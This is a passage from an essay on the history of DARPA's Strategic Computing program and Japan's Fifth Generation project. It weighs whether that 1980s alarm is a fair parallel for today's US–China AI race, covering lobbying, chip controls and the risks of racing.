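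Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, succeeded him in November 1987 and was even more pessimistic. He ended the IntelliCorp and Teknowledge contracts. The planners had pictured the whole program as a pyramid, with "machine intelligence" near the top. A new plan for the second phase, which DARPA never released, listed it as one item under "software".

No annual report or testimony to Congress mentioned Strategic Computing after 1988, according to Salisbury, and its AI goals had disappeared by 1990. What remained became part of a government-wide initiative in high-performance computing, which built fast parallel machines and networks, mainly for scientific calculation. Salisbury's own evidence points to a gradual decline, although she writes at one point of the program's "eventual collapse". DARPA cancelled the robot vehicle and the general expert system outright, but nobody seems to have cancelled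 Strategic Computing itself. Its managers stopped using the name and moved the parts that worked into a program with better prospects. Roland and Shiman call their chapter on these years "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing".

They conclude that the program failed "for want of connection", meaning that its parts never came together in one system, and that management changes and political interference made it harder to connect them. Gwern thinks better management would have made little difference. The fast computers arrived, but the expert systems could not use them because nobody knew how to collect and organise knowledge on the scale required. The general expert system is evidence for Gwern's view, since it failed as a component before anyone could connect it to much.

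Strategic Computing's record also bears on the argument about why ICOT's machines found so few users. The program used mainstream American tools and had the armed forces as customers, yet its general-purpose AI fell short at a similar point. This makes the shortage of usable knowledge a more convincing explanation for both outcomes.

### The case for the program

In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the technology-policy writer John Alic argued that it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. The program had too many different aims to be judged by a single measure, and military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field.

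Several parts of Strategic Computing look good in hindsight. DARPA's money helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work. However, Thinking Machines, one of the main beneficiaries, sold 90 per cent of its large parallel computers to federal agencies and defence contractors and then went bankrupt. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognised 1,000 spoken words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

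The robot vehicle also had a successor in NavLab, which Carnegie Mellon had built with DARPA's support but without the demonstration schedule that Martin Marietta had to meet. A graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, taught a neural network to steer, and in 1995 a later NavLab drove itself for 98 per cent of a trip from Washington to San Diego. Its software combined ideas from that network with a simpler model of the road. This was real progress towards what DARPA had wanted, but it came late and drew little on the large expert systems in the original plan.

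Supporters' boldest claim is about DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. The American military used it before the 1991 Gulf War to schedule the movement of people, vehicles, food and ammunition from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, claimed that DART repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI within a few months. The Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1994 but qualified it with "reportedly". Roland and Shiman make a smaller claim, that DART saved more than Strategic Computing had cost.

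None of these accounts gives a figure for the savings or explains how they were calculated, and Reis was speaking for the agency that had paid for the work. The claim is not absurd, since the war cost about $60 billion and a small improvement in moving an army can be worth a great deal. Gwern remarks that savings on that scale could equally show how wasteful military planning had been, or how little anyone had spent on AI. DART is good evidence that a specialised planning program could be very useful, but the claim about thirty years of funding is unproven.

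### The national effort that the book wanted

*The Fifth Generation* had warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing without a national effort. The country made one, though not in the form of the national laboratory the book preferred. Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much in dollars as Japan's project. It missed its main AI goals and the United States still kept its lead, so the lead cannot have depended on winning a contest to build machines that reason.

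Much of it came from the personal computer business, which Kahn had overlooked. Roland and Shiman point out that he planned his program just as the personal computer was taking off, and that most computer professionals looked down on the new machines. Companies competing to sell them soon spent far more on research and development than DARPA's $1 billion.

Public money still mattered. The Commerce Department attributed America's lead in AI largely to more than thirty years of Pentagon support. The department was arguing for more federal funding at the time, but DARPA had paid for much of the field since the 1960s, usually by backing researchers it trusted and letting them choose their problems. Strategic Computing was meant to be more tightly planned. Roland and Shiman judge that Kahn's approach looks more realistic in retrospect than Cooper's, and that a basic research program should aim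 for a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. McCarthy had given similar advice in 1983.

The warnings continued after the Japanese project ended. In 1993 the American market for AI was about twice as large as the rest of the world's combined. Yet when the Commerce Department surveyed the field for its assessment, 31 of 34 companies and 20 of 22 universities said the United States was losing ground. The universities were especially worried about Japan.

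## Whether the episode is a fair parallel for a US–China AI race

In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to that year. People who remembered Japan's 1981 announcement already had a cautionary argument. In that argument, a rival government publishes an ambitious plan, other countries read it as a threat, and experts who stand to gain from a response amplify the alarm. Governments spend heavily to match the plan, and the threat then proves much smaller than they feared.

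For this argument to work, the 1980s must really have followed those steps, and China today must resemble the Japan of that time.

### Garvey's history of the first alarm

In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, the historian Colin Garvey (2018) traces the alarm to an earlier funding crisis. AI's founders had won military money in the 1950s and 1960s by promising machines that would soon match human thought. When the machines did not appear, DARPA cut its support, and Feigenbaum remembered the cuts as the "end of Eden". Garvey argues that Feigenbaum then found another way to appeal to American funders, who might pay to stop Japan from getting AI first even if they would no longer pay for what it might do for them.

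Japanese planners had consulted Feigenbaum and other Western experts. At the Tokyo conference where they announced the project, he gave an invited keynote that praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project. Garvey treats the tour as part of a campaign for funding, and Feigenbaum, who had cofounded two AI companies, stood to gain. But he may also have admired the plan and sincerely feared that it would succeed.

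In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019), an article in Pacific Historical Review, Garvey argues that the Americans misread the project. He calls it the first large national AI programe free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open, international and aimed at public goods, with no plans for commercial products. American computer experts still presented it as an economic threat to their country's dominance. Policymakers across the developed world believed them and funded their own AI projects, and people later remembered the Japanese project as a failure. Garvey places it between the state-funded American science of the Cold War and the privatised system that replaced it. He concludes that AI's course was set by the choices of governments, companies and individuals, not by the technology itself.

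Most of this fits the record. ICOT welcomed foreign researchers and gave its software away at the end. The phrase "free of corporate profit motives" is harder to accept, because a ministry of trade and industry paid for the project and electronics firms staffed it.

Garvey also overstates how directly the American response followed from the book. He says the industry consortium in Austin and Strategic Computing appeared within months of it, although Kahn's proposal for Strategic Computing was older than the book. Garvey's complaint that nobody held the Western programmes to the standard they applied to Japan's is fair for the early 1990s but not for later, since Roland and Shiman had judged Strategic Computing a failure by 2002.

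### Who makes the comparison

Few people name the Fifth Generation when they discuss China, and the clearest examples come from before 2022. The blog post *A.I. parity with the West in 2020* (2018) responded to a summary of the Chinese plan that gave dates for reaching parity with the West, making major breakthroughs and becoming "the envy of the world". The dates reminded the blogger of the Japanese project, and the post quoted Shapiro's old trip report on ICOT's ten-year plan.

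Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, called the 1980s the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian economic power, and drew policy lessons for the second, with China. But he did not consider the Japanese and Chinese threats equal. In 2018 he had written that the Chinese threat "may have some substance behind it", because China was investing heavily, linked civilian research to its military and aimed at "world domination in AI by 2030". McCorduck describes the same goal as becoming the leading centre of AI innovation, so Garvey may have read too much into China's plan, as he says Americans did with Japan's.

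*'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, a 2021 essay from the free-market Mercatus Center, includes *The Fifth Generation* in a long list of alarmed books about Japan. It advises readers to separate serious analysis from fear-mongering and to distrust forecasts about whole economies. It points out that the writers who worried about Japan hardly considered China. But it calls China a far more serious threat than Japan ever was, citing China's human rights abuses, hostility to democracy and military ambitions.

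Commentators in 2025 and 2026 have mostly drawn parallels with the wider Japan scare rather than the Fifth Generation project. *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, opens with a warning about Chinese economic conquest, then reveals that a columnist wrote it about Japan in 1988 and that only the names have changed. Frey's *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025), in Foreign Affairs, compares present fears about Chinese robotics and AI with the mood of the 1980s. Its title suggests that the United States won a real competition, not that the scare was a false alarm. *Japan's Long Return to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the Fifth Generation project, but as part of Japan's own history.

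The wider scare about Japan is a poor guide to whether an alarm about AI is false, because parts of it were justified. The 1983 warning about Japanese machines that reason was wrong, but, as Frey notes, American producers did abandon the market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip.

McCorduck herself gave China a chapter of her 2019 memoir but seems not to have discussed the Fifth Generation as a precedent. She relied largely on Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned venture capitalist in Beijing, who compared the shock of a computer's victory over China's best Go player with Sputnik. Lee thought China was strong at turning existing methods into products and expected the next fundamental breakthrough to come from the West. McCorduck found the American us-against-them reaction predictable. She still took China's rise seriously, reporting that its investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's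 AI venture capital in 2017.

### Critics who leave Japan out of it

Other critics of race framing use recent evidence. Transformer describes how companies have cited competition with China in their lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. Two defence contractors, Palantir and Scale AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would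 let China take the lead.

This seems very similar to the second step of the cautionary argument, with far more money at stake than Feigenbaum's two companies had. It doesn't show that the warnings are false, and Transformer accepts that some of the people giving them have legitimate concerns, so its evidence about China matters more. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state drive for AGI would require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

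Gregory Kulacki (2025) reaches a similar view in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. Kulacki, who works on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, was reporting on a Chinese university expert's remarks at a meeting in Tokyo. The expert said that hundreds of small and medium-sized firms were competing to sell useful products, and that some people in China were interested in AGI but it was not driving the Communist Party's policy. One unnamed speaker is thin evidence, though the account is consistent with the documents that Transformer cites. Kulacki adds that American trade restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology and may even have sped it up. That is a reason to doubt the restrictions, but it hardly suggests that China is a weak competitor.

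Both pieces are about what China wants, but a country can become very strong in AI without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence, and its aims can change. Nicholas Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, also thinks that talk of a race obscures China's own reasons for pursuing AI, which he traces to decades of treating science as the engine of development. But he describes a state that has succeeded in using science this way, with an economy that grew roughly a hundredfold in four decades.

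### Why China may be different

ICOT made its machines thousands of times faster but didn't get the reasoning it wanted. Today's methods improve much more with investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how, for at least a decade, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has performed steadily better with more data and computing power. A government or company that can pay for more of both can therefore expect results in a way that MITI could not. *How China Caught Up on AI*, in TIME, lists China's strengths in such a contest as a huge number of engineers, low costs and a state-led development model.

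Chinese companies also have products that compete abroad. When the start-up DeepSeek released a highly competitive chatbot in early 2025, commentators immediately compared it to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. TIME reports that MiniMax, which first became known for cheap AI video, now serves customers around the world and offers models that rank well on text, video and audio benchmarks.

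A comparison with Sputnik is better evidence that people were surprised than that China is strong, and the Asialink essay itself expresses doubt that China can win. Even so, the contrast with Japan is striking, because ICOT struggled to find users even for free software.

AI already helps engineers write the code for new AI, and Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility that each generation of systems will speed up work on the next. A small lead might then grow quickly, and a country that waited for proof that it was behind could be too late to catch up. ICOT's workstations posed no such risk. Rendall and colleagues call these forecasts highly uncertain, and sceptics they cite reply that new ideas must still pass through procurement and production. But if the forecasts are even partly right, Americans may not have as long to find out whether China is a threat as they had with Japan.

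The defenders' favourite precedent is the atomic bomb. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that talent and steady research funding made the wartime project succeed, and that China is applying this lesson while the United States risks forgetting it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

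China's weak point in the AI race is computing power. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to rely entirely on computing power. If computing power is what makes models better, the shortage should hold China back at the frontier, even if its cheaper models find buyers. But the shortage may not last. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

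How much that matters depends on what winning means. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) that technological leadership depends less on inventing technologies than on spreading them through the economy. That favours a strategy like AI+, which a country can pursue without the most advanced models.

### Other points of comparison

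ICOT staked its project on logic programming and special hardware. American companies come closest to making such a single large bet today, spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the view that ever more computing power will lead to AGI. According to Transformer, Chinese opinion is more varied, and several prominent scientists there believe that general intelligence will need a body that can act in the physical world. A shortage of chips may partly explain this variety. The American bet is supported by much better results than logic programming was in 1982, but if it stalled, the United States would have more to lose.

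The Japanese project also belonged to a ministry, MITI, and some companies took part only because MITI made them. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *The Geoeconomics of Generative AI Development Race* describes private companies as the main force behind today's AI. In China the state sets goals and hands out subsidies, but local governments and private firms do much of the remaining work. Yan Junjie, who runs MiniMax, told TIME that his firm improves its models to increase its revenue. A company with that motive is less likely to build something nobody wants, so China has partly avoided the problem that undid ICOT.

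If companies lead, though, the contest may be between them rather than between countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who holds that the existing race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. On either view, learning that China was far behind would not be enough to slow the American companies.

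The comparison is weakest on military matters. Japan was an American ally in 1983 and still is. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) counts Japan among the partners that control key parts of the AI supply chain. If ICOT had succeeded completely, American firms would have lost sales and the Pentagon might have bought some computers from an ally. China is a nuclear-armed rival, and underestimating it could do far more harm.

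Overestimating China could also do more harm than overestimating Japan did in the 1980s, when a false alarm mostly wasted money. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's less cautious choices, including accepting a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. It also cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race could take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

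Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a country might lose it, it might lead to war, or people might lose control of machines much more intelligent than themselves, whichever country built them. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race and want the United States to avoid provoking one. The precedent gives little help to either side on the question of control. The concern in *The Fifth Generation* was who would own the machines, and Japan's disappointing machines are no evidence of whether people could control much better ones. A careless American laboratory would be dangerous even without a rival, though it would have less reason to hurry.

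### Can a mistaken alarm pay for itself?

Some people would accept all the criticism of the 1980s alarm and still be glad it was raised. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the program a success because "We've got the money." A more respectable argument is that good research stays useful even if the reason for funding it was wrong. Strategic Computing did leave behind valuable work on speech recognition, parallel computers and military planning.

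DARPA's later record offers some support. Its attempts in the 1980s to combine different AI abilities in one system did not succeed, as Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) acknowledge in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The agency tried again in the 2000s, with the Grand Challenges, which led to the first self-driving cars, and a project on personal assistants that produced Apple's Siri. However, Brachman and colleagues credit DARPA's persistence over decades, and the cuts of the mid-1980s showed that a scare about a foreign rival does not reliably produce such persistence. Some of the research might also have gone ahead without any alarm.

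The defence also depends on what people use the alarm to ask for. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted a national laboratory. Some requests today are similar, such as a government commission's 2021 call for more federal research money and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, which also cited China. But OpenAI has cited the need to beat China in asking for faster construction of data centres and fewer copyright limits on training data, and others have cited it in arguing against safety testing. If China turned out to be further behind than Americans feared, the extra research would still have some value, but skipping the tests would be much harder to justify.
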